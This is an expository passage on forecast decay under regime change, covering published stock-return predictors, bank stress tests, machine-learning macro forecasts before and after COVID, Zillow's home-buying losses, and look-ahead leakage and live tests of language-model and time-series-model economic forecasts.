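Financial markets offer some of the best evidence that people's reactions weaken a forecast. If a study shows that some characteristic of a company predicts high returns, investors who read it can buy shares in such companies. Their purchases raise the price, which lowers later returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect for 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns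 and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They compared returns during the original study's sample, between the end of that sample and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

In the original samples, the average portfolio returned 0.582% a month. Allowing for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimate that monthly returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower after the sample ended and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. Some investors will have acted on working papers before publication, so the 26% fall is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical accident. Subtracting 26% from 58% leaves 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of investors learning from the research.

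Other findings support this interpretation. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks rose, as did short selling of those with low predicted returns. Returns fell less where trading on the predictor was costly or risky. McLean and Pontiff reject both the hypothesis that publication had no effect on returns and the hypothesis that it eliminated them.

The division into 26 and 32 points depends on statistical accidents being equally common among all the predictors in each period. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a follow-up, finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much risk-adjusted performance drops, with larger drops for newer predictors. That pattern fits both faster trading on new research and more overfitting in recent studies. Other variables linked to overfitting also help to predict the drop.

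### How long might people take to adjust?

In Lucas's examples, people know the policy rule. In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, Shi (2021) simulated households that have to discover a change for themselves. Shi calls them AI agents because they learn by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to favour those that earn more reward. They represent economic actors who consume and save, unlike the language-model agents that carry out economic analysis.

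Each simulated economy contains one representative household. In every period it decides how much of its goods to store and how much money to hold, and its reward depends on how much it consumes. Holding money makes purchases cheaper, but inflation erodes the money's value. One neural network chooses the household's actions and a second estimates their long-run reward. The household varies its choices at random, which Shi calls exploration, and learns from a memory of past results.

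The household first learns to live with an inflation target of 2%. The government then speeds up money growth to match a target of 10%, without announcing it. At first the household keeps holding about as much money in real terms, and its consumption falls by 40%. It cuts its money holdings only after about 600 to 700 periods, and consumption then recovers. Households that explored more adjusted sooner. In a separate comparison, a household that had never experienced such a change began to adjust only around period 1,000, later than households that had been through one or two. The most exploratory household did best around the change, but a moderately exploratory one did better over the whole simulation, because random choices waste resources when nothing is changing.

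An econometrician in this economy would have trouble dating the shift. Inflation jumps when the policy changes, but the demand for money appears stable for hundreds of periods and then moves without any further policy change.

These delays can't be converted into months or years, because the periods in this version have no calendar length, Shi did not fit the learning speed to human behaviour, and the household hears no central bank announcements. Shi (2025) revised the study for AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. In the revised version, a period is a day, and money growth rises from zero to 1% a day, enough to multiply prices almost 38-fold in a year. Shi chose such an extreme change partly because the households struggled to detect small ones. The households live under the old policy for about 27 years and the new one for about 60.

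The revised results show the households after those 60 years of learning, so they measure the lasting effects of imperfect adjustment, not how long adjustment takes. Consumption was nearly the same as before the change. The more exploratory household had cut its money holdings by 25% and the less exploratory one by about 22%, while a household with full knowledge of the new policy would have cut them by around 90%. The less exploratory household also had 0.6% less wealth than the other. Shi argues that such agents avoid the limitations that the Lucas critique exposes, because their behaviour adapts. But how they adapt depends on the exploration setting, which now serves as a deep parameter. Shi acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated this setting from data.

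### Firms that react to a regulator's model

When financial regulators use a model to predict how investors will trade, those investors have both the means and the motive to study the model. Clayton and Coppola (2026), in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, trained a neural network to predict who will sell what in a crisis. They used the holdings of non-bank investors, such as funds and pension schemes, with nearly $40 trillion in wealth. Gilson (2026), in *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*, reports that the model predicted trading accurately in the crash of 2020, although its training data ended in 2019.

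No regulator was acting on the model in 2020, so its success then can't show how accurate it would be in use. Coppola told Gilson that investors might buy fragile assets because they expect the model to prompt a rescue. They might also move their risks to parts of the financial system that the regulator can't see. An earlier version of the work, *Financial Regulation and AI* (Clayton and Coppola, 2025), includes such reactions in its theory by letting portfolios respond to both the regulator's choice of model and its policy rule. In this theory, the predictions still improve welfare because they help the regulator target its interventions, and they are more useful when the regulator also understands what an intervention causes. This result is for an optimal regulator in a model economy, and evidence from actual regulation may differ.

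Bank stress tests already give firms a reason to study a regulator's models. Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would fare in a severe hypothetical recession. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the estimate affects a bank's capital requirement. If a bank's main capital ratio starts at 13% and falls to a projected low of 10%, the 3-point drop, plus a year of planned dividends, determines the extra capital it must hold.

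The same document proposed publishing full details of the models every year, partly so that banks could see how much capital each line of business would require. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported a worry that banks would use the details to "game the result". Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed's board nevertheless adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The reforms include annual public comment on the models and scenarios, and averaging results over two years. A bank that knows the models can look for loans whose losses the models underestimate. If many banks buy the same kind of loan, the models' errors will be largest where the banks have concentrated their risk.

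## How much accuracy have economic models lost in practice?

One way to measure how much accuracy models lose when the economy changes is to compare the same models' errors before and after the change. This requires a benchmark, because some periods are harder for any model to forecast. Goulet Coulombe's May 2026 test divides each model's RMSE by that of a benchmark autoregression with four lags. A ratio above 1 means the autoregression was more accurate.

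### Six US variables before and after COVID

The test covers forecasts of unemployment, GDP, industrial production, housing starts, inflation and the term spread (the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields), made one, two and four quarters ahead. Goulet Coulombe refitted the models every two years on a sample that begins in 1961. The earlier test period has 51 quarters, from 2007 to 2019, and includes the financial crisis. The later one ends in early 2025. For housing starts, inflation and the spread, it starts in 2021 and has only 17 quarters. For the other three variables, it starts in 2022 and has only 13, because their rebound from the lockdowns would have distorted the scores. Neither period includes the worst of the pandemic.

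The table gives the ratios for one quarter ahead, before and after COVID. LGB+ is Goulet Coulombe's hybrid of trees and linear terms. Kernel ridge is a penalised regression that can fit curves, and TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on artificial data tables. "Forecasters" refers to the median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The last row shows the number of ratios below 1 at all three horizons.

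| | Random forest | Gradient boosting | LGB+ | Kernel ridge | Neural network | TabPFN | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 → 1.43 | 0.86 → 1.51 | 0.67 → 1.39 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 0.94 → 1.41 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| GDP | 0.93 → 1.06 | 1.02 → 1.40 | 0.91 → 1.07 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.89 → 1.14 | 0.90 → 1.02 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 → 1.06 | 1.01 → 1.28 | 1.01 → 0.97 | 1.06 → 1.36 | 0.99 → 1.61 | 1.12 → 1.37 | 1.21 → 0.89 |
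| Housing starts | 1.02 → 0.91 | 1.08 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.06 → 0.94 | 1.12 → 1.13 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 1.02 → 0.84 |
| Inflation | 0.96 → 1.18 | 1.06 → 1.58 | 0.90 → 1.03 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.96 | 1.02 → 1.16 | 0.86 → 1.59 |
| Term spread | 0.96 → 0.98 | 1.06 → 1.21 | 1.06 → 0.80 | 1.07 → 0.90 | 1.20 → 0.82 | 1.05 → 0.82 | none |
| Ratios below 1 | 12 → 5 of 18 | 6 → 3 of 18 | 8 → 8 of 18 | 8 → 9 of 18 | 11 → 7 of 18 | 10 → 6 of 18 | 8 → 8 of 15 |

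A second hybrid, which alternates between trees and linear terms on a fixed schedule, had nine ratios below 1 before COVID and four after it. The seven machine-learning models beat the autoregression in 64 of 126 comparisons before COVID and 42 of 126 after it. Much of the drop came from unemployment forecasts. The hybrid had been the best model for forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead, but its ratio doubled. At two quarters ahead, the ratio for plain gradient boosting rose from 0.92 to 2.91.

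Accuracy before COVID was a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. The professional forecasters went from the lowest inflation error in the table to the highest. Kernel ridge had been unremarkable on inflation but became the best method at all three horizons, with ratios of 0.94, 0.70 and 0.76. Its unemployment forecasts, however, were the worst in the table in both periods, which is hard to reconcile with Goulet Coulombe's description of it as the strongest machine-learning method of the later period.

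These ratios measure lost accuracy only indirectly, because the autoregression also got worse. If the autoregression's error rose by half while a model's ratio doubled, the model's error tripled. A failing benchmark can also make other models look good. For GDP a year ahead, every model in the table beat the autoregression after COVID. The random forest's RMSE was 35% lower than the autoregression's, but its average absolute error was only 6% lower, which suggests that the autoregression missed very badly a few times. Goulet Coulombe advises reading the later ratios for unemployment and industrial production as a ranking of the models.

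Thirteen quarters are also too few to be sure of most of the differences. The hybrid's error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 39% above the benchmark's after COVID, but the test statistic for this difference is only −0.80. Its absolute value would need to be about 2 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Kernel ridge's statistic for unemployment does exceed that threshold, at −2.09.

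### The recession that did not come

The hybrid's forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part, so Goulet Coulombe could trace errors to particular inputs by shuffling one input's values across quarters and measuring how much the error grew. If the error shrinks instead, the input was making the forecasts worse.

After COVID, output of nondurable materials and consumer spending on services worsened forecasts of industrial production through the linear part of the model. Materials output had usually fallen sharply before recessions, and after the 2022 rate rises it pointed to another one. Goulet Coulombe suggests that disrupted supply chains had made the signal misleading. A linear term can't adjust for that because its slope is fixed.

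Linear terms were not the only problem. Plain gradient boosting, which uses only trees, forecast a larger rise in unemployment than the hybrid did, and neither rise happened. Ridge regression, which is entirely linear, held up fairly well. Its ratios for GDP after COVID were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.66, and its ratio for industrial production one quarter ahead improved from 1.12 to 0.96, though it did badly on inflation. A factor model, also linear, worsened from 0.99 to 2.56 on the same industrial production forecast. Ridge may have held up because it spreads small weights over hundreds of related inputs, so no single input can move the forecast far. The hybrid adds its linear terms one input at a time, choosing whichever best matches the remaining error.

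Housing did slow down after the rate rises, and the alternating hybrid forecast this well, with a ratio of 0.83 one quarter ahead. Building permits had been its best predictor before COVID but made the forecasts worse afterwards, and the ratio of inventories to sales became one of the main inputs. The forecast can be written as a weighted average of past outcomes. In September 2022, the largest weights were on the preceding year and on 1981, when mortgage rates approached 18%. The housing crash of 2007–08 had almost no weight, which makes sense because it was caused by bad loans, not high interest rates. So the model had a relevant precedent for housing, but its industrial production forecasts were wrong because they relied on inputs that had preceded earlier recessions.

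The professional forecasters were the only ones in the comparison not to predict a recession. Their error ratio for unemployment a year ahead fell from 0.91 to 0.49, and they beat the autoregression on industrial production at every horizon. Goulet Coulombe credits their judgement and up-to-date information, and describes their record outside inflation as solid in both periods. That description is generous, because their GDP errors after COVID were 20% and 31% above the benchmark's at one and two quarters ahead.

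### Absolute or squared errors

Some of the damage depends on what an analyst asks the computer to minimise. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 economic series. They fitted most of their models to the pinball loss, which for a forecast q of an outcome y is

τ·(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y is below q

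Minimising the quantile loss gives a forecast that the outcome should stay below with probability τ. When τ is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the forecast is a median. At 0.95, the loss weights underestimates 19 times as heavily as overestimates, so the forecast describes a bad but plausible rise in unemployment.

US unemployment rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020. If a model that usually misses by 0.1 points missed that month by ten, the month would count as much as 10,000 ordinary months under squared loss, and as much as 100 under absolute loss. Refitting the model under squared loss with that month in the sample can therefore change the coefficients a lot to reduce one error.

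In a chart by Chi and colleagues, forecasts fitted to pinball loss stay plausible after the outbreak, while those fitted to squared loss swing erratically. The chart has no error figures for the squared-loss forecasts. Its caption labels them as ordinary least squares, which normally has no penalty on large coefficients. If that label is exact, the missing penalty could explain part of the instability, because ordinary regression with 130 inputs is unstable even without an outbreak.

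Their main results include a before-and-after comparison in which accuracy did not fall. They chose the models' settings using forecasts for 1980–1999 and tested them on forecasts for 2000–2024, refitting every month. At one moderate level of complexity, the loss for the 95th percentile was 20% below that of a constant forecast in the earlier period and 29% below it in the later one. For the median, a simpler model's advantage was fairly steady, at about 6% in the earlier period and 5% in the later one, which includes both the financial crisis and the pandemic. They did not use data vintages, so real-time accuracy might have been somewhat worse.

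Absolute loss limits the influence of outliers, which helps when they are temporary but can hurt when the economy changes for good. In the earlier example of 480 months with inflation near 2% and 60 months near 6%, the constant forecast that minimizes squared loss is the mean, 2.44%, while the one that minimizes absolute loss is the median, about 2%. If inflation returns to about 6%, the median forecast misses by about 4 percentage points and the mean forecast by about 3.6.

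### Adding structure in advance

Building economic knowledge into a model might help compensate for scarce data from a new regime. *SciML in the Wild* (July 2026) tested this on annual data for 23 countries. Each model forecast five indicators one year ahead: GDP in dollars, growth, inflation, government debt and external debt. Two of the five model types had built-in assumptions, such as that growth returns to an average and that debt interacts with growth. One was a neural network penalized for violating these assumptions, and the other was a hybrid that added a learned correction to preset equations.

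The score was R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts whose squared error equals that of predicting the average outcome, and negative for forecasts whose squared error is larger. The median across countries was −0.16 for ARIMA, a simple statistical model that here forecasts each indicator's change from its latest value. It was −0.84 for a neural differential equation, which learns how the indicators move together without preset assumptions, −6.3 for the hybrid and −13.4 for the penalised network. ARIMA scored highest in every country except India, but its score was positive in only six countries.

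*SciML in the Wild* concludes that structure hurts forecasts when it does not match the economy. The best evidence is that removing the penalty improved the penalised network's forecasts in most countries. But other results in the study suggest other causes. A standard recurrent network with no built-in assumptions had a median of −10.9, almost as bad as the penalised network's. In the hybrid, removing the learned correction and keeping only the preset equations improved the forecasts in 18 of the 23 countries, so the flexible part seems to have done more harm there than the structure.

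The choice of data may explain part of the ranking. With the study's usual split, a series that starts in 1990 is tested on 2019 to 2024, and one that starts in 1960 is tested on 2014 to 2024. GDP and external debt in dollars tend to grow, so many test values would have been higher than any in the training data. ARIMA starts from the latest level, which helps when values rise above the training range. The study also found almost no correlation between the volatility of a country's growth and how far the penalised network fell behind, so regime changes are not an obvious explanation for the differences between countries.

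The assumptions were also rough guesses, not economic theory, so these results are weak evidence about the structural models that central banks use. Those models can also leave out something important. In *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, Michl, the governor of the Czech National Bank, recalls that in 2022 the bank's structural model indicated that the koruna would strengthen only if the bank kept raising interest rates. The model did not account for Czech firms that had begun to borrow in euros because euro interest rates were much lower, which weakened the effect of the bank's policy. Michl was defending a decision to hold rates at 7%, so his account is not neutral.

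### A nowcast taken out of service

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a regular nowcast of US GDP in 2016. It suspended publication in September 2021, explaining that pandemic uncertainty and volatile data had caused problems for the model. It resumed two years later with a new version.

Both versions are dynamic factor models. The original had fixed parameters and assumed normally distributed shocks with constant variance. Such a model cannot distinguish a one-off collapse from ordinary movements in the economy, so the extreme figures for spring 2020 affect its estimate of the current state and, when the staff refit it, its parameters.

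In the new version, the typical size of shocks can change over time, and the model can treat an extreme figure as an outlier. Long-run growth can also drift, so the model depends less on a fixed mean. The bank now also publishes ranges around the nowcast. These changes address several of the weaknesses described earlier. We cannot tell from the suspension how much accuracy the old model had lost. The staff may have withdrawn it partly because they could no longer tell when to trust it.

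### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners, making light repairs and trying to resell them within a few months. Its profit depended on how accurately it forecast their resale prices. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow reported buying 9,680 homes and selling 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for some of them than it now expected to sell them for, and it warned of further losses of $240–265 million in the next quarter. The home-buying business lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

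Zillow's management blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and in the summer of 2021 the rise began to slow. A model that adjusts late will underestimate resale prices during the fast rise and overestimate them during the slowdown. Zillow's results fit this pattern. It made more than planned on homes sold in the spring, then overpaid for homes in the summer.

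There are at least three other explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers, worried about falling behind competitors, had raised offers above what the pricing system recommended. The company had also run short of workers to renovate the homes, so in October it had stopped signing new purchase contracts. Delays meant it held homes longer, so it had to forecast further ahead.

The remaining explanation is that owners know things about their homes that a buyer's model leaves out. Suppose half the model's valuations are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept only the high offers, the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. A market shift that made the errors larger would therefore raise losses, even if the errors still averaged zero.

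Opendoor, Zillow's main competitor, faced the same national market in the summer of 2021 and still made money on the homes it resold that quarter, before overheads. This suggests that the market alone didn't make the business impossible. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had jumped and prices had started to fall. A change in the market probably started Zillow's losses, and its decision to buy three times as many homes as it sold made them much larger. The published figures aren't detailed enough to divide the loss between these two causes.

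### A model that matched the economists

The Czech National Bank has a more encouraging result. In a lecture at Kyoto University, which the bank published as *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, its governor compared a random forest with the bank's own staff. The average error for quarterly GDP growth was 0.22 percentage points for the random forest and 0.21 for the economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). Both had the same data on the same day, but the economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the random forest ran without human intervention.

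The comparison is a live test that began in 2023, so by November 2026 it could have included at most about 15 quarters, too few for a difference of 0.01 points to mean much. It also began after the lockdowns and the peak of inflation, so it has no earlier period to use as a baseline for measuring a loss of accuracy.

The task was also easier than most of those in the American test. The random forest estimates growth in the current quarter from dozens of early indicators, including weekly electricity consumption and truck traffic. If the economy suddenly contracts, some of these fall immediately, so the model's estimate can reflect the contraction without the model having predicted it. Goulet Coulombe's random forest had to forecast at least a quarter ahead. The error of its one-quarter-ahead GDP forecasts went from 7% below the autoregression's before COVID to 6% above it afterwards.

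## Do language models and pretrained forecasting models have the same weakness?

A language model's parameters, like a regression's, come from past data, and its developers normally stop changing them once they release the model. Economic events after the training cutoff don't affect these parameters. An analyst can refit a regression within seconds of a new inflation figure, but nobody retrains a large language model that often, so its users work with parameters that may be a year or two old.

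The inputs can be out of date too. An old autoregression still starts from last month's inflation, because the analyst supplies it. A language model with no search tool and no figures in its prompt starts from what it learned before the cutoff. If the cutoff is April 2023 and someone asks in June 2025 for the current inflation rate, the model is in effect forecasting 26 months ahead. In the earlier autoregression with a persistence of 0.8, only 0.8^26, or 0.3%, of a gap between inflation and its old mean would remain after that long. The forecast would be almost exactly the old mean, even if the mean had moved.

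The cutoff date can be hard to establish. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff as April 2023 when it announced the model in November 2023, but as December 2023 in later documentation. Recall also gets worse for dates shortly before the cutoff. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, for past US statistics, and found that its errors grew in the last few quarters before that date. Crane and colleagues suggest this is because people had not yet written much about those quarters, though the sample is small.

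### Backtests that contain the answers

The obvious way to test a language model's forecasting is to ask it to forecast from a past date without using any later information. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, did this with Google's PaLM for US inflation, using dates such as 15 February 2020. For 2019 to early 2023, PaLM's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons.

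PaLM's training data included those years, and Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici acknowledge that most of these forecasts are effectively in-sample. They tested whether the model would ignore information from after a given date. When they told it to pretend that it was January 2020, its answer was that Queen Elizabeth II was alive. Alam and colleagues doubt that such tests prove much, because excluding a famous event may be easier for a model than excluding an obscure statistic.

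A small calculation shows why a good backtest can't settle the matter. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the outcomes and forecasts the rest with a mean squared error of s². Its backtest error is

MSE = (1 − m)·s²

A backtest error of 0.2 could come from a model that has memorised nothing and forecasts with an error of 0.2, or from one that has memorised 80% of the outcomes and forecasts the rest with an error of 1. After the cutoff, the second model's error would be five times the first's.

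*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves a more general version. Finding out how a model would have forecast in 2015 requires the parameters it would have had if trained only on data up to 2015. The actual parameters also reflect later data, up to the training cutoff, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't change them. A poor backtest result is no more informative than a good one, because a model trained on the outcome may still produce the forecast of someone who didn't know it. The same doubt applies to the experiments, discussed later with the inflation surge, that use language models to simulate the forecasters of 2021.

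In one experiment, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, as it does about half the time. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters before this pretend cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. That figure covers about eight quarters at most, too few to show that GPT-4o is worse than a coin toss, but the drop from 98% is much too large to be due to chance.

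Hiding names and dates often fails as well. When the same study removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a conference call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A disguised macroeconomic series would probably be just as recognisable if it included the unemployment figures for spring 2020.

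Leakage can occur even when the model has never seen the text or number in question. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify it as optimistic, while one that has also learned about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. The article is a legitimate input for 2007, but the second model interprets it using knowledge that wasn't available then.

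Language models memorise some economic series better than others. In Crane and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled inflation and unemployment fairly closely back to the Second World War, though it often put inflation too high in low-inflation quarters before 1990. It tracked the business cycle in GDP and industrial production but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its GDP figures also mixed first published estimates with later revisions, regardless of which the prompt requested. A model can therefore leak revised data into a backtest even if it recalls the past imperfectly.

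Crane and colleagues devised a test for a further kind of blending, between one quarter and the next. They asked for GDP growth in quarter t, with an instruction to use no later data, and calculated two quantities:

ε(t) = actual growth in t − the model's figure for t

ω(t+1) = actual growth in t+1 − the professional forecast of it made in t

Let ε be the model's error in recalling this quarter's growth, and ω the part of next quarter's growth that forecasters did not expect. Suppose growth is 2% this quarter, everyone expects 2% again, and it turns out to be −2%. A model that recalls this quarter's growth as a weighted average, with 0.8 on this quarter and 0.2 on the next, will give 1.2%, and its error will reflect next quarter's surprise. Crane and colleagues found that ω helped to predict ε. A very good forecaster might anticipate part of ω, but would have no reason to misremember the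 current quarter because of it. They call the evidence suggestive.

A model simulating a past forecaster must also identify which figures were public at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could often date a data release to within a few days. But on a typical day, it was likely to treat at least one unpublished figure across all the major series as available. When Crane and colleagues changed the prompt to make it less cautious about recent releases, it mistook fewer published figures for unpublished ones but treated more unpublished figures as available.

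Some researchers avoid these problems by training a series of language models, each on text up to a known date. Those models are much smaller than commercial ones, so their results may not apply to commercial models. The other solution is to have models forecast outcomes that nobody knows yet, then wait for the outcomes.

### A live test of inflation forecasts

Alam and colleagues did wait, asking GPT-4 Turbo every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 for US inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. They later asked it almost the same question for dates from January 2019 to April 2024, a backtest covering both sides of the April 2023 cutoff. The table compares the model's current-month estimates, averaged by month, with the Cleveland Fed's daily inflation nowcast. The last column shows the share of months in which each got the direction of change wrong.

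| Period | Type of test | GPT-4 Turbo, MSE | Cleveland Fed, MSE | Ratio | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023 | Backtest before cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% and 18% |
| May 2023 – April 2024 | Backtest after cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% and 8% |
| May 2024 – June 2025 | Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% and 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's squared error hardly changed at the cutoff, and it was lowest in the live test. The ratio rose because the Cleveland Fed's error fell as inflation became calmer and easier to estimate. If GPT-4 Turbo's error had fallen in the same proportion after the cutoff, it would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.23. The two later periods have only 12 and 14 months, so the difference between their ratios of 12.8 and 7.3 means little, but both are far above the earlier 2.2. The jump from May 2023 also suggests that the true cutoff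 was nearer to April than to December, or that the training text from those last months was too sparse to help.

In the backtest before the cutoff, the longer forecasts rose when inflation was low and fell when it was high. In the live test, the twelve-month forecasts started at about the same level each time and followed almost parallel paths, regardless of how inflation had moved since the previous forecast.

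The backtest also shows a direct sign of leakage. For dates in May 2021, 17.5% of the answers put inflation in May 2022 at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the preceding ten years, so this would have been an extraordinary forecast. The actual figure was 8.53% in the seasonally adjusted series that Alam and colleagues used, and newspapers at the time reported a headline rate of 8.6%.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and had no web access, while the Cleveland Fed's model receives new data every day. The live comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would forecast if given the latest figures. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not clearly become more accurate.

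### Does web access solve the problem?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, ran LiveMacroEval, a larger live test with newer models. Four agents, built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, searched the web and produced hourly nowcasts of sixteen US indicators whose official figures came out between 1 December 2025 and 5 May 2026. The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of several dozen professionals.

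The scoring gives most weight to the figures that matter most to investors. For each release, the surprise is the official figure minus the consensus, divided by the usual size of such gaps. Zhao and colleagues used data from 2010 to October 2025 to estimate how far US share prices move in response to a surprise in each indicator. An agent's nowcast implies a surprise, and so a price movement. If SS is the sum of squared differences between implied and actual price movements around the releases, the score is

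(SS of consensus − SS of agent) / (SS of consensus + SS of agent)

The consensus forecast implies no surprise and scores zero. GPT-5 scored +0.004, so its squared error was 0.8% lower than that of the consensus, a difference well within the margin of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Qwen3 model scored about −0.03, or 6% more error than the consensus. The smaller Qwen3 model scored −0.122, about the same as a simple time-series model that used only each indicator's past values. Three tests found no evidence that the agents were copying the consensus or the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts.

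Up-to-date information evidently helps a great deal, since GPT-4 Turbo did much worse than the professionals without it. But the tie is less impressive than it sounds, because share prices move for other reasons even in the half-hour around a release. Much of the error is therefore the same for every forecaster, which makes their scores more similar. GPT-5's score also falls slightly below zero if its last five nowcasts replace the final one.

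The agents were weakest on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall. The agents had little room to beat the consensus on consumer price inflation, because it was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure in four of the five months.

The March 2026 inflation figure came closest to testing how the agents handle a sudden change. Petrol prices rose by 21.2% in a month, and annual inflation was 3.3%, while core inflation was 2.6%. In the week of 2–7 April, GPT-5's median nowcast was 2.5%. On 8 April, the government reported that petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning of higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its nowcast that day and ended at exactly 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished at 3.42% and the larger Qwen3 model at 3.2%. The smaller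 Qwen3 model stayed between 2.6% and 2.7% throughout.

All four agents had the same prompt and the same ability to search. Zhao and colleagues did not record what each one looked up, so only the timing links GPT-5's revision to the two reports. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast is a small model that does not search, but its daily oil and petrol price inputs captured the shock, and it was in the correct range (2.8% or higher) at every hourly check.

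A language model can also rely on old knowledge even when it has access to new data. The larger Qwen3 model kept its unemployment nowcast at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3–4.4%. Unemployment was last at 3.9% in the spring of 2024, so the model may have been repeating a figure from its training data.

Zhao and colleagues also selected three months in which an indicator sharply reversed direction. The table shows each agent's last nowcast before the release, as a percentage change from the previous month.

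| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

In each case, all four agents missed in the same direction because they stayed too close to the recent trend. Averaging their nowcasts would not have helped much, since the mean for retail sales was 0.55%, less than a third of the actual rise. The professionals were close on durable goods and retail sales but also expected industrial production to grow.

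These three cases were chosen after the fact, and a one-month reversal is not a regime change. Staying near the trend may be sensible for series this noisy. But it resembles the pull towards an old mean in a fitted autoregression, and it would cause repeated errors if a reversal were permanent. Five months of releases can't show how long the agents would take to adjust in that case.

A second test, on releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026, compared ways of organising an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent scored −0.080 with a plain prompt and −0.055 with a financial-analysis plug-in. A team of three agents scored +0.020, with one gathering figures, another checking them independently and a third reconciling their results. GPT-5 had tied with the consensus in the spring but scored −0.118 in these weeks, which gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the period.

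The team's advantage came partly from caution. Let κ be the size of the price movements that an agent's nowcasts imply, relative to the size of the actual ones, and φ the correlation between the two (calculated without subtracting their averages). The agent's squared error relative to the consensus is then

1 + κ² − 2κφ

This is below 1 only if κ is less than 2φ. If φ is 0.2, an agent that predicts movements half as large as the real ones will do worse than the consensus, while one that predicts movements a fifth as large will do better. On average, the team's nowcasts differed from the consensus by 0.26 times the indicator's usual surprise, compared with 0.97 for the plain prompt and 0.62 for the official figures. The team also got the direction right for 54% of the releases, compared with 38% for the plain prompt. Its lead over the plain prompt was not statistically significant on the main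 score, but it was on a variant that measures the economic surprise itself instead of the share-price reaction.

All the models in LiveMacroEval date from 2025. Considerably stronger models have come out since, and they may search better and react faster. The agents it tested also had no procedure for changing their own methods after a wrong forecast, unlike some agents discussed later.

### Models pretrained on time series

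A time-series foundation model also has fixed parameters, but it always receives recent data, because the user supplies the history of the series for it to continue. Some models, such as Amazon's Chronos, sort the values into numbered bins and predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Others, such as Google's TimesFM, take short blocks of consecutive values as input. Most rescale each series first, so that unemployment in per cent and GDP in dollars have similar ranges.

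Pretrained models therefore have a different weakness from models fitted to a single series. An autoregression fitted to inflation that averaged 2% has that mean built into its parameters. A pretrained model has no stored mean for a series it has never seen, so it has to infer from the supplied history whether a jump to 6% is likely to last. Its forecast depends on what usually followed such jumps in its training data. Chen and Wang consider the handling of changing means and regimes the least developed part of these models, because rescaling is a practical device that does not represent long-run relations between variables.

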